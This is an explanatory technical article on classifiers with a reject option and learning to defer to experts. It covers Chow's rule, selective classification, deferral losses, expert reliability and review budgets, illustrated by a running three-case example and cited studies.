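# Learning to defer: reject options, surrogate losses, and what happens when hand-offs shape the model's own training

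## What does it mean for a model to reject a case or defer it to an expert?

A machine-learning classifier ordinarily returns an answer for every input, even when it is likely to be wrong. A classifier with a reject option can decline a case. Learning to defer also specifies who decides the case instead, such as a doctor, a moderator or a second model, whose answer then becomes the answer of the whole system. Both approaches need a rule for which cases the model keeps and a training procedure that produces this rule from data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives medical diagnosis and engineering as fields where a wrong prediction can have serious consequences, and adds that people still save time if they have to step in on only a small number of cases.

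Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, illustrate the difference between rejecting and deferring with an online forum that receives too many messages for its moderators to read. A model decides whether to flag each message. If the model can reject, it learns to recognise messages on which it tends to err, such as sarcastic ones, and sets them aside. If it can defer, training also compares the moderators' past decisions with the correct labels, and the model sends moderators the messages they judge better than it does.

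### Losses, best rules and surrogates

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. On the forum, the input is a message and the labels are "flag" and "leave". The same input can have different correct labels because it omits context. For example, a message about an event outside the platform may be a threat or a joke. The class probability is the chance that a particular label is correct given the input. If "flag" has a class probability of 0.75, about 75 out of 100 messages with the same features should be flagged.

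The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The expected loss, or risk, is the average loss over the whole population of cases, so for the zero-one loss it is the error rate. The Bayes-optimal rule has the lowest expected loss that any function of the input can reach. Under the zero-one loss, it picks the label with the highest class probability for each input. For the messages just described, it chooses "flag" and is still wrong a quarter of the time, and no other function of the same features would be wrong less often. The probability that the best answer to a given case is wrong is called the conditional error, which is one quarter for these messages.

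In practice, training searches only a model class, the set of functions that a chosen design can represent, such as all straight-line boundaries between two groups of points or all settings of the weights in one neural network. The Bayes-optimal rule may lie outside that set. Hendrickx and colleagues list this mismatch as a reason to reject, along with labels that the input does not fully determine. More training data removes neither problem. The paper separately treats inputs unlike anything in the training set, where the model has to extrapolate.

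The zero-one loss is also hard to minimise. A tiny change to a network's weights usually flips no label, so the loss stays the same and the training algorithm has no slope to follow. Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that replaces the true loss during training. The most familiar surrogate, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. With two labels, it is 0.60 when that probability is 0.55 and 0.11 when it is 0.90, although the model picks the right label both times and the zero-one loss is 0. A surrogate is useful only if minimising it also leads to a low true loss, which is hard to achieve for systems that defer.

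### A task with three kinds of case

Suppose a task has two labels and three equally common kinds of case, A, B and C. A model and an expert can each answer any case. Each error adds 1 to the loss, whether the model or the expert makes it, and consulting the expert adds a further 0.05 each time.

| Kind of case | Model right | Expert right | Model's expected loss | Cost of deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
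| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.833 | 0.25 | 0.217 |

The cost of deferral is the expected loss from passing a case to the expert, which equals the expert's chance of error plus the consultation fee. For kind A, this is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The average loss per case is 0.25 if the model handles every case and 0.217, including fees, if the expert does.

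Suppose the model's figures hold for every case of a kind, so that 0.95 is the class probability of whichever label the model picks on an A case. All three figures exceed one half, so the model already picks the likelier label everywhere and is Bayes-optimal for the input it receives. The expert can still beat it on kind C, because an expert may have information that the input lacks. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) includes this possibility in its set-up and mentions privacy as one reason why such information may never reach the model.

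Within each kind of case, the model and the expert err independently, so the expert's chance of being wrong on a C case is still 0.15 when the model is wrong on it. Both are wrong on 0.5 per cent of A cases, 6.25 per cent of B cases and 6.75 per cent of C cases, or 4.5 per cent overall, and no rule for handing cases over can get those right. A system that sorts cases by kind can still beat either of them working alone, because the expert is weaker than the model on A and much stronger on C.

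### Fixed cost, limited coverage, or a particular expert

In the oldest formulation, a correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a fixed loss between the two, whatever the case. The best policy, known as Chow's rule, is to answer when the conditional error is at most the rejection loss and to reject otherwise. This formulation doesn't specify who handles rejected cases, so only the model's columns in the table matter.

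The penalty for rejecting a case can be hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that disengages itself while the car is moving. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, add that errors and rejections are sometimes measured in different physical units. Selective classification avoids the penalty by using coverage, the share of cases the model answers itself, and selective risk, its expected loss on those cases. A designer can require a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk, or cap selective risk and maximize coverage.

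In the example, at a coverage of two thirds the model keeps A and B, which lowers the selective risk from 0.25 at full coverage to 0.15. If the selective risk must not exceed 0.10, keeping only A stays well under the limit, but keeping all of A and B exceeds it. The best policy keeps every A case and a random third of the B cases, for a coverage of four ninths.

Franc and colleagues proved that the fixed-cost formulation and both versions of selective classification lead to the same kind of strategy. It uses the Bayes-optimal classifier, accepts a case when the conditional risk is below a threshold, rejects it when the risk is above, and randomises at the threshold if necessary. The formulations differ in how the designer sets the threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv used labelled data to set one for a network with about 6.5 per cent error on CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class set of small images.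 They asked for at most 1 per cent error on accepted cases, with a guarantee meant to hold with probability 99.9 per cent. On held-out images, the network answered 78.6 per cent of cases and got 0.92 per cent of those wrong.

A model that defers also takes into account how well the expert would handle the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, describe a model that is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma. A model with a reject option would pass such cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. The same comparison can matter for fairness, because a model that is less biased than the person downstream should pass on fewer cases from the group that person treats unfairly. Madras and colleagues found that deferring could make the combined system both more accurate and less biased, though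 they tested this with simulated decision-makers on partly synthetic data.

The table contains a milder version of the melanoma problem. If we use the expert's average deferral cost, 0.217, as a fixed rejection cost, Chow's rule rejects every B case, because the model's conditional error there is 0.25. But the expert is no better than the model on B and also charges a fee.

The true objective for a system that defers is the deferral loss. Write r(x) = 0 when the model keeps the case and r(x) = 1 when it defers, and let a square bracket equal 1 if the statement inside it holds and 0 if not. With h(x) for the model's label, m for the expert's, y for the correct one and c for the consultation fee, the loss on one case is

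[h(x) ≠ y] · [r(x) = 0] + ([m ≠ y] + c) · [r(x) = 1].

Replacing the sum [m ≠ y] + c with a constant gives the loss for rejection with a fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues used this to prove that rejection is the special case of deferral in which the downstream decision-maker has the same loss on every example. This suggests that rejection approximates deferral well when the expert is about equally reliable everywhere. Punzi and colleagues doubt that experts are usually this consistent, because cases that are hard for the model may be hard for the human too.

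The expert in the formula can be a person or another model, as in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), which describes standard deferral as using the expert's answer unchanged. The cost of deferral can also change over time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model backed by experts with limited time, where each deferred question joins a queue and can delay the ones behind it. The experts in this setup always answer correctly and charge the same for every review, so the cost of deferring a question depends only on the length of the queue and the time left, not on the question itself.

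Researchers use "reject", "defer" and "abstain" loosely. Mozannar and Sontag call the function r a "rejector" even though the cases it rejects go to an expert, and Punzi and colleagues group rejection and deferral under "learning to abstain". For language models, abstaining often has the narrower meaning of answering "I don't know", which is one of the model's possible replies.

### From character recognition to learned hand-offs

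The subject began with machines that read print. Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) treated the recognition of worn or noisy characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. The system would minimise either the expected risk, with a weight on each consequence of its decisions, or the error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. Later work extended the reject option to many kinds of learning algorithm, but mostly left experts out of the objective. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel included an expert in the objective and proposed the name "learning to defer" in a 2017 preprint and a 2018 conference paper. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag introduced a convex surrogate loss for tasks with any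 number of labels. Minimising this loss over all functions gives the best classifier and the best deferral rule.

### How a deferral can return to the model

Learning to reject or defer began as an offline problem. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes the standard setting, in which the learner has a training set of inputs, correct labels and expert predictions. Every training case has a label, whether or not the finished system would have deferred it, and the deferral rule does not affect the data it is learned from. But when a system keeps learning after deployment, its new data come from cases where it has already decided whether to defer. A deferral can then become a training signal in four ways.

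- It can decide which cases get labels, as in the system that Saketos and colleagues study, where only a deferred question ever reveals whether the language model's answer was right.
- It can supply the labels, when the expert's answer enters the training set as though it were the truth, mistakes included.
- It can change the expert, whose skill may grow or fade with the cases that arrive, a possibility that Montreuil and colleagues exclude by assuming that buying an answer affects neither the answers nor the outcome, just as a forecast does not affect the weather.
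- It can earn a reward, when reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) gives the model credit for handing a case over or for replying "I don't know".

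## When should a model decline to answer at a fixed cost?

The average loss over a population is a sum with one term for each input, and the decision on one input doesn't affect the other terms. With a fixed rejection cost c, the best rule therefore chooses between predicting and rejecting separately for each input, taking whichever has the lower expected loss.

Take an input with K possible labels, and write p_k for the class probability of label k. If the model answers k, it is wrong with probability 1 − p_k, and this is its expected loss. The cheapest answer is the label with the highest class probability, p_max. Its expected loss is the conditional error, 1 − p_max. Rejecting costs c whatever the correct label turns out to be. Three things can happen:

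- If 1 − p_max is below c, answering is cheaper and the model should give its likeliest label.
- If 1 − p_max is above c, rejecting is cheaper.
- If the two are equal, both options have the same expected loss.

Under Chow's rule, a model declines when the expected loss from answering exceeds the fixed cost of declining. When the two are equal, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) rejects, while *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (Combes and Ferrie, 2018) answers. The expected loss is the same either way.

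In the running example, a model with a rejection cost of 0.2 answers kind A (conditional error 0.05) and rejects B (0.25) and C (0.45). Its average loss is (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.15, compared with 0.25 for answering everything and 0.20 for rejecting everything. Three quarters of the withheld B answers would have been right. At this cost, rejecting lowers the expected loss whenever the chance of error exceeds one in five, so most answers withheld near the threshold would have been correct.

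### The range of costs that matter

Combes and Ferrie apply the rule to telling quantum states apart, a field where researchers often discard inconclusive measurements without counting a cost. They point out that if discarding has no cost, discarding every measurement gives zero loss, which no other rule can beat. The problem has an interesting answer only if the cost is above zero.

The rejection cost c also has to be below 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of classes. The class probabilities add up to 1, so the highest is at least 1/K, and the conditional error from choosing that class is at most 1 − 1/K, the error rate of a random guess. If c is at or above this limit, rejecting never has a lower expected cost than answering. The limit is 0.5 for two classes, 0.9 for ten and 0.999 for a thousand. Charoenphakdee and colleagues keep c below 0.5 for any number of classes, because the model then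 rejects whenever its most likely class is more likely wrong than right, which suits tasks where wrong answers do harm. With ten classes and a cost of 0.7, by contrast, the model should give an answer that has only a 35 per cent chance of being right.

Rejection can stop being worthwhile before c reaches this limit. No case in the example has a conditional error above 0.45, so at a cost of 0.47 the model should answer everything. Combes and Ferrie found the same for distinguishing two equally likely quantum states. The best measurement never rejects for roughly half of the combinations of cost and state overlap they considered, even though rejecting costs less than guessing at random.

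### The rule as an exam score

We can restate the problem as a score of +1 for a right answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An answer that is right with probability p has an expected score of

p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L,

which is above 0 when p exceeds L/(1 + L). This is Chow's rule with c = 1/(1 + L). To check, multiply the loss by −(1 + L) and add 1. A right answer goes from a loss of 0 to a score of 1, a wrong answer from 1 to −L, and a rejection from 1/(1 + L) to 0. The policy with the highest expected score is therefore the one with the lowest expected loss.

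| L | Answer when p exceeds | Equivalent c | Kinds answered | Average score of the best policy | Average score if the model answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A, B, C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | A (B is a tie) | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | A | 0.24 | −0.38 |

At L = 1 the rejection cost is at the two-label limit, so a model choosing between two labels never gains by abstaining. With more labels, the same score rewards abstaining whenever every label is more likely to be wrong than right. Blind guessing among K options has an expected score of zero at L = 1/(K − 1), as on a five-option exam that deducts a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer. Ordinary accuracy is the case L = 0. It gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score, so the rejection cost is 1 and no model gains by abstaining. The threshold identifies the best policy under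 the score, but policy-gradient training, which makes rewarded replies more likely, may not reach that policy.

### How much error a rejection removes

Chow's 1970 paper connects the error rate to the reject rate. Suppose the model rejects every case whose conditional error is above a threshold t. Let R(t) be the share of cases it rejects and E(t) the share of all cases, rejected ones included, that it answers wrongly. Now lower t slightly. The newly rejected cases all have a conditional error of about t, so a fraction t of them would have been errors. If the reject rate rises by ΔR, the error rate changes by

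ΔE = −t · ΔR.

In the example, rejecting C raises the reject rate from 0 to one third and lowers the error rate from 0.25 to 0.10, a fall of 0.45 × 1/3. Rejecting B as well raises the reject rate by another third but lowers the error rate by only 0.25 × 1/3, or 0.083. Each further rejection removes less error. A designer who picks a point on this curve implies a cost of rejection even without naming one, because the slope at that point is that cost, measured in errors.

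Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, wrote both rates for two classes as integrals over the distribution of p_max, and differentiating them gives the relation. They also showed that the rejection rate R(t) is at most the error rate without rejection divided by t. The image network of Geifman and El-Yaniv has an error of about 6.5 per cent, so a threshold of 0.2 on the true conditional error could reject at most about 32.5 per cent of the images.

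Adding up the small changes from a threshold of zero gives the error rate in terms of the reject curve alone:

E(t) = (area under R between 0 and t) − t · R(t).

The formula contains no labels. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* states that the error rate "can be directly evaluated from the reject function". In the example, the model rejects everything for thresholds below 0.05, two thirds of cases between 0.05 and 0.25, and one third between 0.25 and 0.45. The area under the reject curve up to 0.2 is 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2/3 = 0.15. Subtracting 0.2 × 2/3 leaves 0.017, the share of cases that are of kind A and answered wrongly. The area, 0.15, is the average loss of Chow's rule at a cost of 0.2. In general, the area under the curve up to any cost is the lowest achievable average loss at that cost.

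Fukunaga and Kessell (1972), in *Application of optimum error-reject functions*, used this property to test a statistical model on unlabeled samples. Their tests check how well a function of the observations fits the model's predictions.

However, a reject curve can look right even when the probabilities behind it are wrong. Suppose our model swapped its confidence levels, reporting 0.55 on A cases and 0.95 on C cases. Because A and C are equally common, the reject curve would not change, and the formula would still give an error rate of 0.017 at a threshold of 0.2. But the model would now keep the C cases, and we would need labels to discover that the actual error rate was 0.45 / 3 = 0.15.

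### Limits on coverage

A required coverage leads to the same kind of rule as a fixed cost. Suppose a model answers one case with a conditional error of 0.4 and rejects another with a conditional error of 0.1. Swapping them would leave coverage unchanged and lower the expected number of errors by 0.3. No such swap can improve the best policy, so it must answer the cases with the lowest conditional error until it reaches the required coverage.

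If the model must answer half of all cases, it answers all of A and a random half of B. Its error rate on those cases is then 0.117, and the implied cost of a rejection is 0.25, the error rate on B.

Reports of this trade-off often divide the errors by the number of accepted cases instead of all cases. Geist and Wilkinson (1992) did so in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, which covers a test on 58,646 handwritten digits with results from more than 25 organisations. They also measured how often the rejected answers would have been wrong. On a scale where random rejection scores 0 and rejecting only errors scores 1, the earliest rejections of all but three systems scored between 0.53 and 0.74. They called this an inherently inefficient process. One of them then sorted 10,000 of the digits by eye. After setting aside 1.22 per cent as ambiguous, he misread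 0.35 per cent of the images, less than a quarter of the error rate of any system at that reject rate.

However, an honest classifier should not aim for a score of 1. A system that always gives its most likely digit has a conditional error of at most 0.9, so some of the answers it rejects will be right. Geist and Wilkinson noted that a system can reach perfect rejection by deliberately giving wrong answers on images it is about to reject. One entry did something close to this, giving a character that was not a permitted answer on 90 per cent of the images it rejected. This made its rejections look efficient but raised its error rate at full coverage. A steep error-reject curve is good evidence only if the error rate without rejection is also low.

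### When the probabilities are wrong

So far we have assumed that the model has the true class probabilities, but a trained model only estimates them. An estimation error adds loss only when it puts a case on the wrong side of c, and the added loss is the distance between the true conditional error and c.

Suppose the model is overconfident and reports 0.99, 0.90 and 0.82 for A, B and C, when the true probabilities of being correct are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55. At a cost of 0.2, its estimated error is below the cost for all three kinds, so it answers everything. Compared with Chow's rule, it loses an extra 0.05 on each B case and 0.25 on each C case, which raises the average loss from 0.15 to 0.25. It still ranks the three kinds correctly, so if the designer had asked for a coverage of one third or two thirds, the model would have answered exactly the right cases.

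Franc and colleagues define a proper uncertainty score as one that ranks cases by their conditional risk. They prove that, with the right threshold, such a score is enough to build the best rule under a fixed cost, a coverage limit or a cap on selective risk. They also give two ways to learn a proper score for an already trained classifier. One fits a second function to predict the classifier's loss on each input. The other trains the score on a loss that closely approximates the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Both recover a proper score in the limit of unlimited data.

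Errors in estimated probabilities can also change how cases rank by confidence. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) consider two overlapping classes where the estimated probability is too high for one class and too low for the other. Any single threshold then accepts cases of the first class that it should reject, or rejects cases of the second that it should accept, so they propose a separate threshold for each predicted label.

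In the forum example, suppose the model reports 0.99 on A cases and 0.92 on B cases when it answers "flag", but 0.90 and 0.70 when it answers "leave". At a cost of 0.2, it should keep every A case and reject every B case. No single threshold can do this, because it would have to be above 0.92 to reject the B cases answered "flag" and at most 0.90 to keep the A cases answered "leave". Separate thresholds of 0.95 for "flag" and 0.80 for "leave" work. The gain is modest, since a single threshold of 0.80 wrongly keeps only half the B cases, at an extra loss of 0.05 each.

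Fumera and colleagues state that for any reject rate there are class-specific thresholds at least as accurate as a single threshold. This follows because setting all the thresholds to the same value reproduces Chow's rule. How much they help in practice depends on the data and on the search for good values. The search Fumera and colleagues use starts with thresholds so low that the model rejects nothing, then repeatedly raises whichever one increases accuracy most per rejection. It may miss the best combination. On optical and radar images of farmland with five classes of land, the class-specific thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold for both classifiers they tried, at reject rates up to 20 per cent. But they chose the thresholds and measured accuracy on the same 5,820 test pixels. Five thresholds can fit the quirks of a test set better than one can, so some of the advantage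 may not carry over to new images.

### Knowing only the side of the threshold

Charoenphakdee and colleagues avoid estimating the probabilities. They observe that at a cost of 0.2, the model should answer whether a label has a probability of 0.88 or 0.96, so it only has to determine whether the probability is above 0.8.

Cost-sensitive classification can determine whether a label's probability is above a threshold. Suppose a false positive costs α and a false negative costs 1 − α. If the positive label has probability p, predicting "positive" has expected cost α(1 − p) and predicting "negative" has expected cost (1 − α)p, so "positive" has the lower expected cost exactly when p is above α. With two labels and a rejection cost of c, the method trains one classifier with α = 1 − c and another with α = c. The system answers "positive" if the first classifier outputs "positive", answers "negative"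 if the second outputs "negative", and otherwise rejects. With K labels, it uses K classifiers, each separating one label from the rest with α = 1 − c, and rejects when none accepts its label. When c is below 0.5, two labels can't both have a probability above 1 − c, so the optimal classifiers never conflict.

The main benefit is that the method works with any surrogate loss that gives the right answer in ordinary two-class classification, including some that don't allow probabilities to be recovered. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that certain losses of this kind can do better when some training labels are wrong. The drawback is that the cost c is part of the training loss, so a designer who changes it has to retrain the model, whereas a model that estimates probabilities only needs a new threshold.

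### When a limited model is confident in the wrong places

The loss of Charoenphakdee and colleagues recovers Chow's rule if training can reach the best function of the input. But with a restricted model class, the region that a model rejects may have the wrong shape. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) give an example in *Learning with Rejection*, where inputs lie on a line and the classifier h(x) = x − θ predicts one label to the left of the point θ and the other to the right. The usual measure of confidence is the distance from θ, so thresholding it always rejects a band centred on θ. In their example, the model should instead reject everything to the left of some point, which no such band can match.

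For example, let x be spread evenly between −1 and 1. To the right of 0 the label is always positive, and to the left it is negative 60 per cent of the time. The best classifier of this form has θ = 0 and gives the likelier label everywhere. It is always correct on the right and wrong 40 per cent of the time on the left, so its overall error rate is 0.2. At a rejection cost of 0.2, Chow's rule rejects the whole left side and has an average loss of 0.1. Rejecting cases within some distance of 0 instead leaves the loss at 0.2 however wide the band is, because each case rejected on the left saves 0.2 on average and each case rejected on the right adds 0.2. The classifier's labels are already the best available, so the extra loss comes entirely from using distance from 0 as the measure of confidence. A coverage limit doesn't help, because this measure puts the cases in the wrong order, not just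 on the wrong scale.

Cortes and colleagues respond by learning a rejection function alongside the classifier, from a separate class of functions. They report notable improvements over the best existing confidence-based method in several experiments with two labels. However, Charoenphakdee and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ni and others in which, with more than two labels, thresholding the confidence of a network trained with cross-entropy could outperform a jointly trained classifier and rejection function. Both results can hold because a flexible network can come close to the true class probabilities, and thresholding those is optimal, while a linear classifier may not produce a useful confidence score.

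Confidence can also be wrong because an input is unlike anything in the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate rejector that filters out such inputs before they reach the classifier. It can be added to any existing model, but it doesn't use the classifier's output, so it misses ambiguous cases that resemble the training data.

### Recent work on other losses and changing costs

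The derivation at the start of this section also works for losses other than zero-one. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) looks for the best rejection rule for a model that is already trained. That rule is to reject when the expected loss of the model's output reaches c. With cross-entropy, this expected loss is the entropy of the true class probabilities plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The entropy measures how uncertain the label is even for a perfect model, and the divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The rule therefore tolerates less error in the model's probabilities when the input is more ambiguous.

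Soen also derives an alternative rule that rejects less. Chow's rule is equivalent to rejecting an input when exp(−average loss / λ) is low, where λ is a positive constant. The alternative instead averages exp(−loss / λ) over the possible labels. This average is never smaller than the quantity in Chow's rule, so at the same threshold the alternative rejects only inputs that Chow's rule also rejects.

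The two rules differ in how they treat variable losses. Suppose one input has a loss of 1 for certain and another has a loss of 0 or 2 with equal chance. Chow's rule treats them alike. With λ = 1, the alternative scores them 0.37 and 0.57, so it would reject the first input before the second. A designer worried about rare but severe errors would want the reverse. With the zero-one loss, the alternative score falls as the conditional error rises, so a suitable threshold makes the two rules identical. Soen's formulas also use the true class probabilities, which still have to be estimated.

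In a recent study by Saketos and colleagues, deferred questions queue for an expert, so the cost of deferring, c, changes over time but is the same for every question at any one moment. Apart from what the system might learn from the expert's reply, the decision is still Chow's comparison. When the queue is long, c rises, and the model should answer questions that it would have deferred when the queue was shorter.

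## When should a model defer to an expert who can be wrong?

Chow's rule compares the model's conditional error with a cost that is the same for every case. When a declined case goes to a particular expert, the cost varies with the case. In the deferral loss given earlier, it is [m ≠ y] + c, the expert's error plus the consultation fee. A more general version has two constants, a for each error the expert makes and b for each consultation:

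a · [m ≠ y] + b.

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mohri and Zhong, 2024) uses a cost of this form. The running example has a = 1 and b = 0.05.

As before, we can find the best rule one input at a time. If the model keeps the input x, its expected loss is still the conditional error, 1 − p_max. If it defers, the expected loss is a · e(x) + b, where e(x) is the expert's conditional error, the probability that the expert's answer is wrong given x. The model should therefore defer when

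1 − p_max > a · e(x) + b

and keep the case when the left side is smaller. Mozannar and Sontag prove this for a = 1 and b = 0, where the model hands over a case if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best label. Setting a = 0 makes the cost constant and gives Chow's rule again.

If training can reach any function of the input, the expert affects which cases the model keeps but not how it should label them. A more limited model may do better to specialise in the cases it keeps, which is a reason to train the classifier and the deferral rule together.

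In the example, the model's conditional error exceeds the cost of deferral only on C (0.45 against 0.20), so the best rule defers only C.

| Policy | Kinds deferred | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers everything | none | 0.250 |
| Expert answers everything | A, B, C | 0.217 |
| Defer when the model's error exceeds the expert's average cost, 0.217 | B, C | 0.183 |
| Defer when the model's error exceeds the cost of deferring that case | C | 0.167 |

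As noted earlier, the single threshold of 0.217 also hands over B, which wastes 0.05 on each B case.

An expert can be useful without being better than the model overall. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez prove in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) that some deferral policy improves on the best fully automatic model whenever the experts have a lower expected loss than that model on some group of inputs, however small, that occurs with nonzero probability.

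### Why low confidence is a poor reason to defer

A threshold anywhere between 0.25 and 0.45 on the model's error would also have deferred only C. That works because the expert happens to help most on the cases where the model is most often wrong. Suppose instead that the expert is right on 95 per cent of B cases and only 50 per cent of C cases, perhaps because the C messages are ambiguous to everyone. The loss from deferring is now 0.10 on B and 0.55 on C, so the model should defer B and keep C, for an average loss of 0.20. No threshold on the model's error can do this, because any threshold that defers B also defers C. The best threshold defers both, for an average loss of 0.233.

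*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) compared doctors with a neural network at grading photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5 per cent of the time and the network about 4 per cent, measured against a grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion. But the doctors had the lower chance of error on about 5 per cent of the images. With the best division of images between the network and the doctors, the error rate fell to about 3.5 per cent.

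To decide whether the network or the doctors should grade each image, Raghu and colleagues trained two more networks, one to predict the first network's errors and one to predict the doctors'. Ranking images by the difference between the two predictions gave better results than ranking them by the first network's uncertainty, although uncertainty alone still beat both full automation and doctors working alone. Ranking by the true difference in errors, which isn't known in advance, did better still.

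Some of this improvement came from getting more opinions on each remaining image, not from matching images to the better judge. When the network took over some images, Raghu and colleagues gave the freed doctors' time to the rest. In our example, if three experts vote on a C case and err independently, the majority is wrong with probability 0.06, compared with 0.15 for one expert. With a fee of 0.05 for each opinion, the cost is 0.21, slightly more than the 0.20 for one expert. But if the experts' time is already paid for, the extra opinions are worth having. The expert's error therefore depends on how much effort each case gets, which depends on how many cases the model defers.

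A similar problem arises when a reviewer checks the model's answer instead of answering afresh. If the answer is wrong with probability r, and the reviewer corrects a wrong answer with probability q and never spoils a right one, review lowers the chance of error by r · q. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests the difference between r and r · q using 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. Some errors, such as an altered number, had a clear correction in the source, while others, such as an overstated conclusion, did not.

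Park and colleagues compared two rankings for choosing 144 answers to review, one based on risk alone and the other also on how correctable and how serious each error was. Nearly all the answers chosen by either ranking were wrong, but about 43 of the errors in the first set were correctable, compared with about 102 in the second. The test favoured the second ranking, because its designers assigned a correctability value to each type of error, and the type also largely determined which errors the test counted as correctable. When they randomly changed the assigned values by up to 0.1, the advantage remained in every trial. With changes of up to 0.3, it remained in 84 per cent of trials. However, the second ranking left more severity-weighted error unreviewed, and no human reviewers took part.

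If the expert is equally reliable on every case, the model's confidence alone gives the right order for deferral, because subtracting the same expert error rate from every model error rate doesn't change the ranking. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) similarly finds that, for tasks with two labels and a fixed review budget, it is best to review the cases whose scores are closest to 0.5, whatever the distribution of scores. The analysis counts false positives only among the cases that the system accepts automatically, so differences in reviewers' reliability don't affect the ranking. Even so, the most useful cases to review may lie away from 0.5 when the objective is the F1 score, which combines the share of actual positives found with the share of flagged cases that are truly positive.

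### Information that only the expert has

Punzi and colleagues describe the human's answer as a function of the input and a separate variable for the human's expertise, which can include extra features or decision rules. This extra information doesn't change the deferral rule. e(x) is the expert's error averaged over everything the expert might know when the input is x.

Suppose a forum moderator knows the event behind 70 per cent of C messages and always judges those correctly, but guesses on the rest and gets half of them right. The moderator's accuracy on C is 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85, as in the running example. We can estimate this figure from past decisions and correct labels without knowing which messages the moderator recognised. It also doesn't matter whether the model and the moderator tend to err on the same C messages, because the system uses only one of their answers for each message.

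If the model had information about which messages the moderator would recognise, it could defer only those, and the average loss on C would fall from 0.20 to 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.17. A rule based only on x cannot achieve this loss.

Experts also disagree with each other, and averaging their answers hides this. Suppose the correct severity score of a message is 5, and one moderator gives it 2 and another gives it 8. The average is exactly right, but each moderator has a squared error of 9. Okati and colleagues prove that, under squared error, using the average in place of the individual answers biases a system's estimate of its own loss. The bias makes deferral look better than it is. Majority votes cause the same problem with labels. If three out of four moderators are right on every B message, the majority is always right, and the loss from deferring B appears to be 0.05 instead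 of 0.30. The model would then hand over all of B, although each message goes to a single moderator, who is wrong a quarter of the time.

The closer the decision, the more precisely we need to know the expert's accuracy. The model should keep deferring on C unless its estimate of the expert's accuracy there falls below 0.60, which is 0.25 below the true value. On B, it would start deferring wrongly if the estimate rose above 0.80, only 0.05 above the true value. Estimating an accuracy of 0.75 to within 0.05, at two standard errors, takes about 300 expert answers on B cases. Mistakes on B also matter less, since each wrong deferral lowers expected accuracy by only 0.05.

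### A limited number of reviews

Often the expert's time is already paid for, and the limit is how many cases the expert can take. We can then drop the fee and define the gain from deferring a case as the model's conditional error minus the expert's. In the example, the gain is −0.05 on A, 0 on B and 0.30 on C. By the same swapping argument as for a required coverage, the best policy defers cases from largest gain to smallest, stopping when the expert can take no more or the gain reaches zero.

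Okati and colleagues express this as a threshold on the gain, which acts as the price of a review slot. A case should take up a slot only if it saves more expected errors than the slot would save elsewhere. If the expert can take a share s of all cases, the price is the value of τ, at or above zero, that minimises

τ · s + average of max(gain − τ, 0).

As τ rises, the first term grows at rate s, and the second shrinks at a rate equal to the share of cases with a gain above τ. The two rates balance when that share equals s. If the share of cases with a positive gain is less than s, the minimum is at τ = 0 and the expert has unused slots.

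| Share the expert can take | Price of a slot | Cases to defer | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.30 | a random half of C | 0.20 |
| 1/3 | anything from 0 up to 0.30 | all of C | 0.15 |
| 1/2 | 0 | all of C; adding B changes nothing | 0.15 |

The first row needs a random choice because all C cases have the same gain, and a strict threshold of 0.30 would defer none of them. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, show that randomising at the cut-off also makes it much easier to find the best rule under a review budget. Without randomising, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance.

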